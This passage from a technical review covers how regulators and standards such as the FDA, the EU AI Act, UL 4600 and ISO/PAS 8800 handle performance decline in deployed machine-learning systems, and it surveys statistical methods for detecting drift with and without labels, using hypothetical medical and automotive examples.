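In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets it authorise a set of changes in advance. Ferrario and Hatherley describe the plan's early form, which paired a list of expected changes with an "algorithm change protocol" for making them safely. Congress gave the plans a basis in statute in 2022. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks for three parts:

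- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each modification, with criteria that it must pass
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

A manufacturer can then release a listed change without a new submission, provided that it follows the protocol and the change passes.

Such permission can be narrow. A hypothetical plan for the ward alert might allow yearly recalibration only if the adjusted model has a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1 and an AUROC of at least 0.80 on recent patients. Recalibration could correct the slope of 0.71 but would leave the AUROC at 0.78, so the update would fail. The manufacturer would have to retrain the model on new data, and if the plan did not list retraining, the retrained model would probably need a new review.

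A change plan permits updates but does not by itself require the manufacturer to make any. A hospital could run a model for years as its performance declined, while the manufacturer never used an authorised plan for fixing it. However, the 2022 law lets the FDA require a plan to include more, such as performance requirements for the changes and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

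Unlike Article 73, the general US rules on device malfunctions can require a report even when nobody has been harmed. They define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and the specifications include every claim on the label. The manufacturer must normally report a malfunction within 30 days if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. A slow loss of calibration most clearly counts as a malfunction when the manufacturer has made a claim about calibration, so the choice of metric matters here too.

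In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in use, including how to detect and respond to drift. The agency said the request set no new regulatory expectations, so manufacturers still had no general figure for how much decline in performance is too much.

### Safety cases and performance indicators

Most of the AI Act's high-risk articles do not apply to cars, because the EU regulates them through vehicle type approval. Car developers rely more on engineering standards, which have long included monitoring. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists eight steps in a typical functional safety assessment. The seventh is to monitor the system for "anomalies and degradation" and maintain it so that it still meets its safety requirements.

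UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, connects this monitoring to the safety case, in which the developer must support every safety claim with evidence and reasoning. A safety performance indicator tests one of those claims during operation by comparing a measurement with a threshold. Average waiting time for a robotaxi is an ordinary performance metric rather than a safety performance indicator, because it can double without contradicting any of those claims.

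The hypothetical braking system from the previous section shows how an indicator works. The detector is allowed to miss at most 7% of pedestrians, a second sensor misses 10% of those the detector misses, and the car is allowed to fail to brake for at most 1% of pedestrians.

1. The developer writes the claim: at 50 metres, the detector misses no more than 7% of pedestrians.
2. The developer looks for something that the car can record and that the claim predicts. As the car gets closer, it usually detects a person it missed earlier, so its logs can show who was standing there at 50 metres.
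3. The developer sets the threshold at 7% and decides how many pedestrians to count before judging the result.
4. Cars in service record the detections, and the developer calculates the share of late ones.
5. If the claim is true, that share should be at most 7%, apart from chance. A share clearly above 7% therefore shows that the claim is false.
6. The developer finds every higher claim that relied on this one and checks whether it still has enough support.

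Step 5 needs to allow for chance. If a detector misses exactly 7% of pedestrians, it would miss 75 or more in over a quarter of samples of 1,000 pedestrians. It would miss 90 or more in only about one sample in 100, so 90 misses are strong evidence against the claim.

Meeting the 7% threshold supports the claim but does not prove it, because the logs omit any pedestrian the car never detects. The recorded share can therefore be below 7% while the true share is above it.

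Step 6 shows how a false claim affects the rest of the argument. Suppose the detector now misses 9%. The argument that the car is safe because 7% × 10% = 0.7% now rests on a false premise, even though the car is still within its own limit. The developer can repair the detector, or redo the argument with the new figure and show that the second sensor still misses only 10%. Raising the threshold to 9% without redoing the argument would stop the indicator's warning but leave the claim about the car unsupported.

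Indicators can also test the assumptions behind a claim, for example that a car drives itself only in daylight and good weather. This is difficult because, as the National Academies point out, a car may use machine learning to recognise fog or darkness, and the model will sometimes be wrong. If the model misclassifies fog as clear air, the car drives outside its permitted conditions and the indicator records no breach.

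UL 4600 leaves the thresholds to the developer. This suits products with very different hazards, but it also lets a developer choose indicators that rarely fail. An assessor therefore has to check whether each important claim has an indicator that could plausibly show it to be false.

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that may later become a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262, which covers hazards from faulty electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards from a function that performs inadequately without any fault. Most drift falls under ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 has separate clauses on the assurance argument and on measures during operation, but leaves numerical limits to the manufacturer.

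There is less guidance on how a component might come to deviate from required behaviour. *Identifying machine learning deviations*, from the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, gives developers the objective of identifying potential sources of deviation, because a component that met every requirement in development may still deviate in operation. As of April 2024, its entry for practical guidance read "To be determined", so it provided no method for meeting that objective.

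### The duties compared

| Text | What is measured | Who sets the threshold | Does gradual decline alone trigger a duty? | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 15, 20 and 72 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity over the system's lifetime | Mainly the provider, by declaring accuracy levels | Yes, on the broad reading, once the system no longer conforms | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system |
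| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm from an incident or malfunction | The Act defines the harm | No | Report within 2 to 15 days, investigate and correct |
| EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 88 | Frequency and severity of non-serious incidents | The manufacturer, in its technical documentation | Yes, if it produces a significant rise in incidents that could affect benefit and risk | Report the trend |
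| FDA change plan | Whether a planned update passes its tests | The manufacturer proposes, the FDA authorises | No | Release only listed updates that pass |
| US malfunction reporting | Failure to meet specifications or perform as intended | The manufacturer, through its specifications and label | Only if it amounts to a malfunction likely to cause death or serious injury on recurrence | Report, normally within 30 days |
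| UL 4600 | Indicators tied to claims in the safety case | The developer | Yes, once an indicator crosses its threshold | Investigate, then repair the system or the argument |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements on AI in road vehicles | The manufacturer | Depends on the manufacturer's requirements | Act on problems found in operation |
| York deviation guidance | Potential sources of deviation from required behaviour | The developer | No, it concerns analysis in advance | Identify the sources |

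Developers set most of the thresholds, and none of these texts sets a general numerical limit on acceptable decline. To judge whether a system has become unsafe, a regulator must therefore start with the developer's documents. If these contain only an AUROC, or an accuracy figure averaged over all patients, the system's performance can decline seriously without violating any requirement in the table until someone is hurt.

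### Certifying a system that keeps changing

Certification traditionally assumes that a product stays the same until its maker alters it. In *AI Impermanence*, Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when this assumption fails. They use "impermanence" to mean an AI system's tendency to change by accident (for example, when its inputs shift), through occasional updates, or by design, when it keeps learning in use. They interviewed 26 experts between August and November 2022: 14 technical staff, eight researchers and four assessors.

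The experts' main complaint was that a certificate can become inaccurate even when the certified system hasn't changed. Brecker and colleagues cite Instacart, a grocery delivery company whose model for replacing out-of-stock products fell from 93% to 61% accuracy in March 2020, when the pandemic changed what people bought. Certificates under the EU's data protection law can last three years, with yearly checks, if the system does not change substantially. On that schedule, an assessor might have discovered Instacart's problem up to a year late.

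Some failures also come from cases that were always possible but had not yet occurred. One interviewee described a healthcare system that measured people's steps to detect illness and performed well in testing. In use, it misread a person with a rare illness that affects walking, and the developers at first suspected the hardware. Brecker and colleagues recommend that assessors state such limits, because customers may take a certificate as a guarantee.

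They conclude that assessors should base each system's validity period on continued surveillance of its inputs and surroundings instead of a standard term such as three years. Surveillance can fail, so a maximum age for each system is still a useful backstop.

Under the AI Act, reassessment depends heavily on changes to the system. Ferrario and Hatherley explain that a provider needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change to the intended purpose or an unplanned change that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements. If a system continues to learn, changes that its provider determined and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This exemption works much like an FDA change plan. Neither rule would have required a new assessment of the ward alert, because nobody had modified it.

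Brecker and colleagues report that static systems often reach the market while self-learning ones do not, because assessors find constant change harder to handle. They argue that this preference for static systems gives false comfort, since a static model can drift out of compliance too. Their interviewees named the risk of unwanted changes as one of the main reasons organisations avoid retraining. This caution is reasonable, because retraining can make a model worse or introduce bias, but it leaves an organisation with a model that fits its surroundings less well each year.

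Constant reassessment would be expensive. The interviewees thought that assessors often need to re-examine the whole system after each round of learning, because they cannot predict which parts new data will affect, and that monitoring tools cost too much for some uses. Yet the National Academies hold that a system must continually adapt if it operates in an open world, where new kinds of vehicle or disease keep appearing. Plans that authorise changes in advance reduce this conflict between expense and the need to adapt, but a developer can plan only for changes it expects. For example, a hospital might schedule a yearly update to account for an ageing population, and a pandemic could still start between updates.

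The interviews show what practitioners find difficult, but not how often certified systems fall below their requirements. The sample includes only four assessors. The interviews also took place before the EU adopted the AI Act, so the experts could not report how its rules work in practice.

### Which updates users must be told about

An update can restore a system's performance and still mislead its users. Ferrario and Hatherley use the term "update opacity" for cases where the new version gives a different output for the same input and users cannot tell why. This can happen because nobody recorded the change, because the record is in a document that users never see, or because users see the record but lack the time or training to understand it.

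In one constructed example, a system helps doctors decide where to treat stroke patients. After eight months, new software in the hospitals' CT scanners changes the images, so the provider retrains the model on recent cases. Its overall AUROC improves slightly and it still meets every requirement. However, it now recommends transfer to a specialist centre more often for some elderly patients, and more borderline recommendations flip. Four days later, a doctor who doesn't know about these changes leaves a patient under observation who should have been transferred, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system met its requirements, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the changes.

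The AI Act leaves open which updates a provider must disclose. A provider must declare accuracy levels in the instructions, but the declaration may stay true after an update that changes what happens to particular patients. The FDA asks manufacturers to describe in a change plan how they will tell users about updates, which leaves much of the detail to each plan.

Doctors in an emergency would soon ignore notices about every change, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold for telling users. Let m(t) be the list of a system's measurements at time t, such as accuracy and error rates for different groups, and let t₀ be the date of deployment. At each update tᵢ, the provider calculates the distance between m(t₀) and m(tᵢ), for example by adding up the absolute differences. If the distance exceeds a limit ε, the provider tells users, even if the system still meets its requirements. Doctors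 might see a short banner saying that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ, while auditors receive the full record.

This rule can detect only changes that the chosen measurements capture. In the stroke example, overall performance improved, so a list with only overall measures might have shown almost no distance. The provider would have needed to track transfer recommendations by age.

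Comparing every update with the system as first deployed causes another problem. Suppose the system initially recommends transfer for 20% of patients over 75, and ε is 3 percentage points.

| Update | Transfers recommended | Distance from deployment | Change from previous version | Notice to users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5% | 2.5 | +2.5 | No |
| 2 | 17.5% | 2.5 | −5 | No |
| 3 | 24% | 4 | +6.5 | Yes |
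| 4 | 24% | 4 | 0 | Yes |

Doctors receive no notice about update 2, which changes the rate by five points, but do receive one about update 4, which does not change it. The provider could instead compare each update with both the previous version and the last version it told users about. The first comparison would detect the change in update 2, the second would detect small changes that add up over several updates, and neither would trigger a notice for update 4.

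Ferrario and Hatherley leave it to later work to test whether such notices help people rely on a system appropriately. Their rule also applies only when the provider releases an update, so users of the ward alert, which had none, would have received no notice of its decline. To cover that case, the provider would have to run the same comparison on a schedule, even if nobody had changed the system.

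## Statistical theory: detecting decline with and without labels

Once a developer has chosen a threshold, someone has to judge from a limited number of cases whether the system has crossed it. With labels, the main difficulties are collecting enough cases and waiting for their outcomes. Unlabeled data is never enough on its own, however much there is, so the operator must also assume something about what has changed.

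### Testing one window of cases

The simplest check compares a system's recent performance with its performance at validation. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct decline, writes the condition for an alarm as

m(f; D_t) < m(f; D_val) − δ_m

Here m is a metric such as accuracy, f is the model, D_t is a recent window of labelled cases, D_val is the validation data and δ_m is the largest acceptable fall in m.

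This rule does not account for chance. An alert that detects 90% of sepsis cases on average will detect fewer than 85% in about one of every eight batches of 50 cases, even if its performance has not declined. A statistical test uses a window large enough to make such chance drops rare.

Suppose a sepsis alert had a sensitivity of 0.90 at validation, meaning that it detected 90% of the patients who had sepsis. The hospital wants to know if this falls to 0.85. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if sensitivity is still 0.90, and it wants an 80% chance of an alarm if sensitivity has fallen to 0.85. This second probability is the test's power. The number of sepsis cases it needs is

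n = [(z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ = 0.90 and p₁ = 0.85, and z_α = 1.645 and z_β = 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. The top of the fraction is 1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.357 = 0.794. Dividing by 0.05 and squaring gives about 252.2, so the hospital needs 253 cases. It raises an alarm if the alert misses 34 or more of them, compared with about 25 expected at the old sensitivity.

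Only patients with sepsis count towards the 253. If 7% of patients have it, the hospital must follow about 3,600 patients. At 150 patients a day, that takes 24 days. A label lag of eight weeks, the longest for the diagnostic tool in Kopanitsa's study, extends the wait to 80 days. Even then, the test has a one in five chance of missing the decline.

Smaller declines take much longer to detect. Detecting a fall to 0.88 requires 1,471 cases, or about 21,000 patients, which is 140 days of admissions, not counting the lag. Detecting the fall to 0.85 within an age group that makes up a tenth of a hospital's patients takes 240 days.

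### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A hospital would normally repeat the test. If it repeats it monthly on new patients and the alert's performance never declines, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

Recalculating one test as data accumulate causes a similar problem. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) simulated streams of up to 1,000 values with a constant mean and calculated an ordinary lower confidence bound on that mean, set to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound was wrong at about that rate when calculated once per stream, but when it was recalculated as values arrived, the share of streams with at least one error soon exceeded 10%.

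An operator who tests repeatedly can keep the overall false-alarm probability within a limit δ by dividing δ among the tests, for example by giving test number i a share of 6δ/(π²i²). These shares never add up to more than δ, however many tests there are. But with δ at 10%, the tenth test's share is only 0.06%, so raising an alarm at that test requires much stronger evidence. The correction is also stricter than necessary, because successive tests share most of their data and their false alarms tend to coincide.

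### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum chart, a method from industrial quality control, updates a running score after every labelled case:

S₀ = 0, S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + w_t)

A CUSUM chart adds a weight w_t to a running score S_t after each result and raises an alarm when the score reaches a limit h. The weight is the logarithm of the ratio between the result's probability after the decline and its probability before it. For the sepsis alert, if sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.85, a missed case adds ln(0.15/0.10) = 0.405 and a detected case subtracts 0.057, so about seven detections cancel one miss. The score drifts back to zero at a sensitivity of 0.90 and rises by about 0.012 per case on average at 0.85. The score cannot fall below zero, which prevents a long run of good results from hiding a later decline.

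The limit h determines both the false-alarm rate and the detection delay, which is the time between a decline and the alarm. These are approximate averages, counted in sepsis cases:

| Limit h | Cases before a false alarm | Cases to detect a fall to 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,700 | 180 |
| 4 | 5,300 | 260 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 340 |

Raising h from 3 to 5 makes false alarms about nine times rarer and adds 160 cases to the delay, or roughly 2,300 patients at 7% prevalence. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the extra missed cases would cause and how soon staff would start to ignore false alarms.

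The chart also treats the old sensitivity of 0.90 as exact, although the developer estimated it from a sample. If the true value was 0.88 from the start, a chart with h = 4 would raise an alarm about every 900 cases instead of every 5,300, and the hospital would investigate even though sensitivity had not declined.

### Sequential risk tracking

Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for uncertainty about performance both before and after release. They define risk as the expected value of some bounded loss, such as the error rate. Their procedure has three steps:

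1. Before release, the operator uses labelled validation data to calculate an upper confidence bound U on the original risk.
2. As labels arrive during use, the operator updates a lower confidence bound L_t on the current risk. This bound is a confidence sequence, built so that it probably never exceeds the true risk at any time, rather than only at one chosen time.
3. The operator raises an alarm when L_t > U + ε_tol, where ε_tol is the increase in risk that the operator will tolerate.

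If U has probability δ_S of being wrong and the confidence sequence has probability δ_T of ever being wrong, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T, however long the monitor runs and however often someone checks it. A cumulative-sum chart has no such guarantee, because it will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough.

The tolerance ε_tol separates harmful drift, which raises the risk by more than the operator accepts, from harmless drift, which changes the data but has little or no effect on the risk. The two can't be reliably told apart by how the data look. When Podkopaev and Ramdas corrupted images of handwritten digits, only moving the digit within the frame consistently harmed their classifier, although this is arguably the corruption that would trouble a human reader least.

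The guarantee makes the method conservative. In one simulation with 1,000 validation cases, the alarm sounded only once the lower bound was about 7.5 percentage points above the error rate measured at validation. Uncertainty about the original risk accounted for about 2.5 of those points, and the tolerance accounted for the other 5.

When the data drift gradually, the method tracks the average risk since release, which dilutes a late decline. If a model errs on 10% of its first 1,000 cases and 20% of later ones, its average error does not pass 15% until it has processed another 1,000 cases. An operator can instead start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm when any of them does. The average time before a false alarm is then at least 1/δ, so an operator who wants that average to be at least 5,000 cases must set δ to 0.0002. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*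 (2023) shows that, for a related method, larger increases in risk are detected sooner on average.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) extend the approach in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*. They treat monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that the risk is still within its limit, and control the false-alarm rate while the data keep changing. MAPIE, an open-source library, implements Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. According to MAPIE's documentation, the test still needs at least some labels.

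Labels can mislead as well as arrive late. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* discusses a sepsis alert that reduced deaths in hospital by making high-risk patients more likely to receive antibiotics. Clinicians' earlier experience with the alert affected how often they responded to it. If they respond more often as they come to trust it, they will prevent more of the events it predicts. A monitor that compares predictions with outcomes could then report a decline even though the model hasn't changed.

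### Making a few labels go further

An operator who can label only a few cases can have another model supply provisional labels for the rest. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, correct for the mistakes in those provisional labels. In its simplest form, their estimate is

risk = (error on unlabelled cases, using provisional labels) + (true error on labelled cases − error on those same cases, using provisional labels)

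Suppose the error rate computed from provisional labels is 8% on the unlabelled cases and 6% on the labelled cases, where the true labels give 11%. The provisional labels understate the error rate by 5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the unlabelled cases is 13%. Zhang and colleagues use such estimates in sequential risk tracking and give the provisional labels less weight when they are unreliable.

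The tests of the method used one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per time step. On images with gradually increasing noise, the average risk passed its limit at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for a monitor that used only the true labels. A monitor with no labels never raised one. On a language model that received harder questions from step 200, the risk passed its limit at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the monitor that used only true labels did so at about step 530. A better labelling model shortened the delay further, with the average alarm at step 450 for GPT-4.1 and step 509 for a much smaller model.

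The correction assumes nothing about the quality of the provisional labels, but the cases with true labels must be a random sample of current cases. If true labels arrive eight weeks late, the correction reflects the mistakes in the provisional labels from eight weeks ago. The correction will also be biased if staff mainly label cases that look suspicious.

### Why unlabelled data are not enough

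Two versions of the hypothetical ward from the background section show how a model's decline can be undetectable without labels. On ward A, the model's estimates are still correct. On ward B, the new virus has lowered the share of patients with a fever who have sepsis to 8%. Everything the hospital records about patients before their diagnosis is the same on both wards.

| Patients | Number | Model's estimate | Sepsis cases on ward A | Sepsis cases on ward B |
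|---|---|---|---|---|
| With fever | 500 | 20% | 100 | 40 |
| Without fever | 500 | 4% | 20 | 20 |

At an alarm threshold of 10%, the model flags every patient with a fever. It detects 100 of 120 sepsis cases on ward A (83% sensitivity) and 40 of 60 on ward B (67%).

A monitor without labels can use only the inputs, the model's outputs and perhaps some random numbers. These have the same distribution on both wards, so the probability of an alarm is the same too. If the operator allows a 5% chance of a false alarm on ward A, the monitor has only a 5% chance of detecting the problem on ward B. For the same reason, any single estimate of sensitivity must be wrong by at least 8 percentage points on one of the wards.

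Accuracy under arbitrary concept drift cannot be known from unlabelled data, however many patients the data covers. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that unlabelled data can reveal the distribution of inputs as precisely as one likes and still leave open how the correct answers are distributed among those inputs. It uses a similar pair of cases to prove a limit for models that output a set of possible answers.

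Unlike the virus in the example of the two wards, a real virus would probably also change patients' ages, symptoms or laboratory results, and a monitor could detect those changes. But it would then be detecting data drift that happened to accompany the concept drift, and the size of the data drift would not show how much accuracy had fallen. However, *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that a monitor without labels can detect more than data drift if its operator makes assumptions.

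### Tests on inputs and on disagreement

A two-sample test compares a reference set of inputs with recent ones and estimates how often a difference at least as large would arise by chance. For a single measurement such as temperature, the test might use the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For images or long patient records, an engineer can train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier does clearly better than guessing on inputs it was not trained on, the distribution has changed. Engineers can run the same tests on the model's outputs.

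Such a test detects change without showing whether the change matters. It raises an alarm if only the share of patients with a fever rises, although the model is still correct, and it misses the model's errors on ward B. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* that engineers nevertheless use drift as a stand-in for performance when they have no labels. An operator who does this assumes that harmful changes also alter the inputs or outputs, and that most harmless ones do not.

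Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, look for disagreement between versions of a model instead. Several versions may fit the training data about equally well and still give different answers on unfamiliar inputs, where they cannot all be right. Their method, D3M, gives the model's last layer a range of plausible settings instead of a single one. It works as follows:

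1. On a batch of familiar cases, the monitor samples many sets of predictions from the plausible settings.
2. For each set, it calculates the share of cases where the prediction differs from the model's main prediction, and it keeps the highest share.
3. It repeats this on many familiar batches to learn how much disagreement is normal.
4. On each new batch, it raises an alarm if the highest share exceeds, for example, 90% of the values from familiar batches.

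The researchers compared D3M with other methods on three datasets where the model was known to perform worse: heart patients from other hospitals, a newer version of a standard image test called CIFAR-10, and tissue slides from another hospital. With 50 unlabelled cases and a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%, these were the detection rates for five of the methods:

| Method | What it examines | Heart patients | New image test | Tissue slides |
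|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier test | Old and new inputs | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Kernel test (MMD-D) | Old and new inputs | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Black-box shift detection | Old and new outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Detectron | Disagreement | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | Disagreement | 69% | 74% | 99% |

On the new image test, both input tests raised alarms less often than the 10% permitted for false alarms, so they were useless for detecting that decline. The classifier test performed best on the heart patients. No method in the table was best on all three datasets. D3M's detection rate on the heart patients varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs. D3M has a practical advantage over Detectron because it needs no further training during use and no access to the training data, which matters if those data are medical records.

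Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether D3M ignores harmless drift. They trained a model on hospital admissions before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then applied it to later half-year periods. Its performance barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms. When they instead trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested on mixtures with more patients of other ages, performance fell and all the methods detected the change.

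Their guarantees depend on disagreement rising when performance falls and staying low otherwise. This condition fails in Ward B because the inputs are familiar and every version of the model gives the same answers as before.

### Assuming that something stayed the same

Other methods assume that one part of the joint distribution P(x, y) is fixed and calculate the rest. Importance weighting assumes that P(y | x) has not changed. It gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble current ones and recalculates performance. If a model is right for 85% of patients with a fever and 97% of the rest, its accuracy is 91% when half have a fever. If that share rises to 80%, the estimate becomes 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 97% = 87.4%. The estimate can be very good under pure data drift, but it would not change on ward B.

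Under label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but P(x | y), the distribution of features among patients with and without it, stays the same. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) uses this assumption to detect changes as unlabelled data arrive. As a simple illustration, suppose the sepsis alert flags 90% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the others. At 7% prevalence, it flags 15.6% of all patients. If that rises to 18%, prevalence must have risen to (0.18 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 10%. But this calculation assumes that sensitivity is still 0.90, so it cannot detect the fall to 0.85 in the earlier example.

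A third approach, optimal transport, matches new records with old labelled ones to minimize the total distance between them, then assigns the old labels to the new records. It assumes that the recorded inputs changed while the correct answers stayed the same, as happens when a sensor or data feed breaks.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show how much the choice matters. They used a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel, and compared two scenarios in which recorded activity fell. In one, users really became less active. In the other, a faulty step in the data pipeline recorded zero activity for a random half of them. The table shows the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1.

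| What happened | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Pipeline recorded false zeros | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption held, but did worse than assuming no change when its assumption failed. When both changes happened together, the old score was more accurate than either estimate.

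Leest and colleagues therefore recommend recording faults in the pipeline directly. An engineer can then reproduce a known fault on old labelled data and use the unaffected inputs to adjust for changes in the population. When they added missing values to the cancellation data, their method estimated the F1 score with an average error of 6.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 9.9 for importance weighting and 11.2 with no adjustment. On loan defaults with missing values, however, their method had an error of 3.4 points, compared with 2.9 for assuming no change. In a twelve-week demonstration, where labels took 37 days to arrive, the estimate also missed a sharp decline in week 8 that the introduced faults had not caused.

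### Estimating accuracy from a model's confidence

A classifier usually attaches a probability to its answer. If these probabilities were calibrated, their average would equal the model's accuracy, and an operator could read accuracy off the outputs. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, compare several corrections that engineers fit on labelled validation data:

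- Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a number T, chosen so that average confidence equals accuracy on the validation data.
- Difference of confidences subtracts the validation gap. If average confidence was 96% and accuracy was 90%, the gap is 6 points, and an average confidence of 91% on new data implies an accuracy of 85%.
- Average thresholded confidence finds a threshold that 90% of validation cases exceed, matching the accuracy of 90%. If 83% of new cases exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 83%.

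One correction for all classes works poorly when some classes are rare, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Li and colleagues therefore fit a separate correction for each class. They tested both versions on 197 shifts, which included corrupted photographs and images of skin lesions from seven other sources. These are the average errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points:

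| Method | One correction for all classes | A correction for each class |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 7.33 | 7.06 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.40 | 9.76 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 4.38 | 3.50 |
| Thresholding after temperature scaling | 4.45 | 2.93 |

Estimates of sensitivity were much worse. Correcting each class separately reduced their average error from 20.4 points to 15.0, which is still three times the fall from 0.90 to 0.85 that the hospital wanted to detect. Safety requirements often concern sensitivity, so a good estimate of overall accuracy may not help much.

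The ranking of methods also varies between comparisons. Difference of confidences had the largest errors in Li and colleagues' tests but performed very well in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025), which tested methods under data drift and label shift. Some methods that paper adapted from related problems gave excellent estimates in some settings and failed badly in others. An operator would therefore need to test a method on shifts like those expected in use, but may not know what those shifts are.

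These corrections all assume that the relation between confidence and correctness on the validation data still holds. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises existing methods for taking all their evidence from the model they evaluate, because drift can bias that model's predictions. It adds guidance from a second, more general model. This helps if the second model makes different mistakes. On ward B, however, a second model trained on the same old patients would probably share the first one's error.

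*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares average confidence with a version of optimal transport as ways to estimate a radar detector's error rate without labels. The transport method was less affected than average confidence as the detector's predicted mix of classes moved away from the expected mix, and most of its estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate. It uses the mix of classes in the training data as its reference, so its estimates could be wrong if the real mix changed.

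### Monitors that learn to predict errors

A second model can also monitor the first by predicting its errors. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues train this second model on labelled data to predict the size of each error. They choose a cut-off for the predicted error above which most cases have large errors. During use, the monitor uses a confidence sequence to track the share of cases above the cut-off and raises an alarm when that share has clearly increased.

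The second model only has to rank cases roughly by error, which is easier than predicting each error exactly. On artificial shifts in four datasets, the cut-off method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On real shifts in US census data from different states and years, the cut-off method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false. It took about 430 cases on average to raise an alarm.

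The false-alarm guarantee assumes that small-error cases the monitor wrongly places above the cut-off do not become more common during use. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in their experiments. Even when the assumption holds, the monitor may miss a new kind of error.

Engineers must also decide which parts of a system to monitor. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, by Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, proposes a framework for this but reports no new experiments. Engineers start from the system's requirements and map each route that data take, including inputs, outputs and results passed between models. They add a monitor wherever a fault on a route could break a requirement, test the monitors, and keep logs so that they can later find failures the monitors missed. A heart-disease system, for example, might need separate monitors for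 its ultrasound images, heart traces and patient records.

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, built a monitor for a single component, a network that reads speed-limit signs for a self-driving car. Unlike most methods above, theirs connects its warnings to levels of safety:

1. They chose two conditions that could make signs harder to read, haze and blur. Haze mixes each pixel x with a fog colour C, so that x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC, where ε is the strength of the haze. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours.
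2. They applied every combination of five levels of haze and five of blur to 4,110 clear images. This produced 25 datasets with 102,750 images in total.
3. They measured the sign reader's accuracy on each dataset. On the clear images it was 98%.
4. They labelled each dataset by safety level. At 70% accuracy or more the car could drive normally, between 40% and 70% it had to limit its speed, and below 40% it had to stop or hand over to a person. The three levels contained 15, 7 and 3 datasets.
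5. They pooled and shuffled the images within each level and set aside a fifth of them for testing.
6. They trained a second neural network to assign an image to one of the three levels.
7. They tested this network, which chose the right level for 92% of images.

The thresholds are illustrative, and developers of a real car would need to derive them from its safety case. The 92% accuracy is also less impressive given that a monitor that always answered "drive normally" would be right for 60% of the images, because 15 of the 25 datasets have that label. Each photograph appears in 25 versions, so a random split almost certainly put versions of the same photograph in both the training and test sets, which can inflate accuracy. The test images also contained only the artificial haze and blur used in training, so the experiment doesn't show how the monitor would perform on real fog, snow or a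 cracked lens.

The monitor also learns only the average accuracy for a given level of haze and blur, so it would rate a clear image as safe even if the sign reader had misread it. If a country redesigned its signs, the monitor might give no warning, because the new design would not make the images hazier or blurrier.

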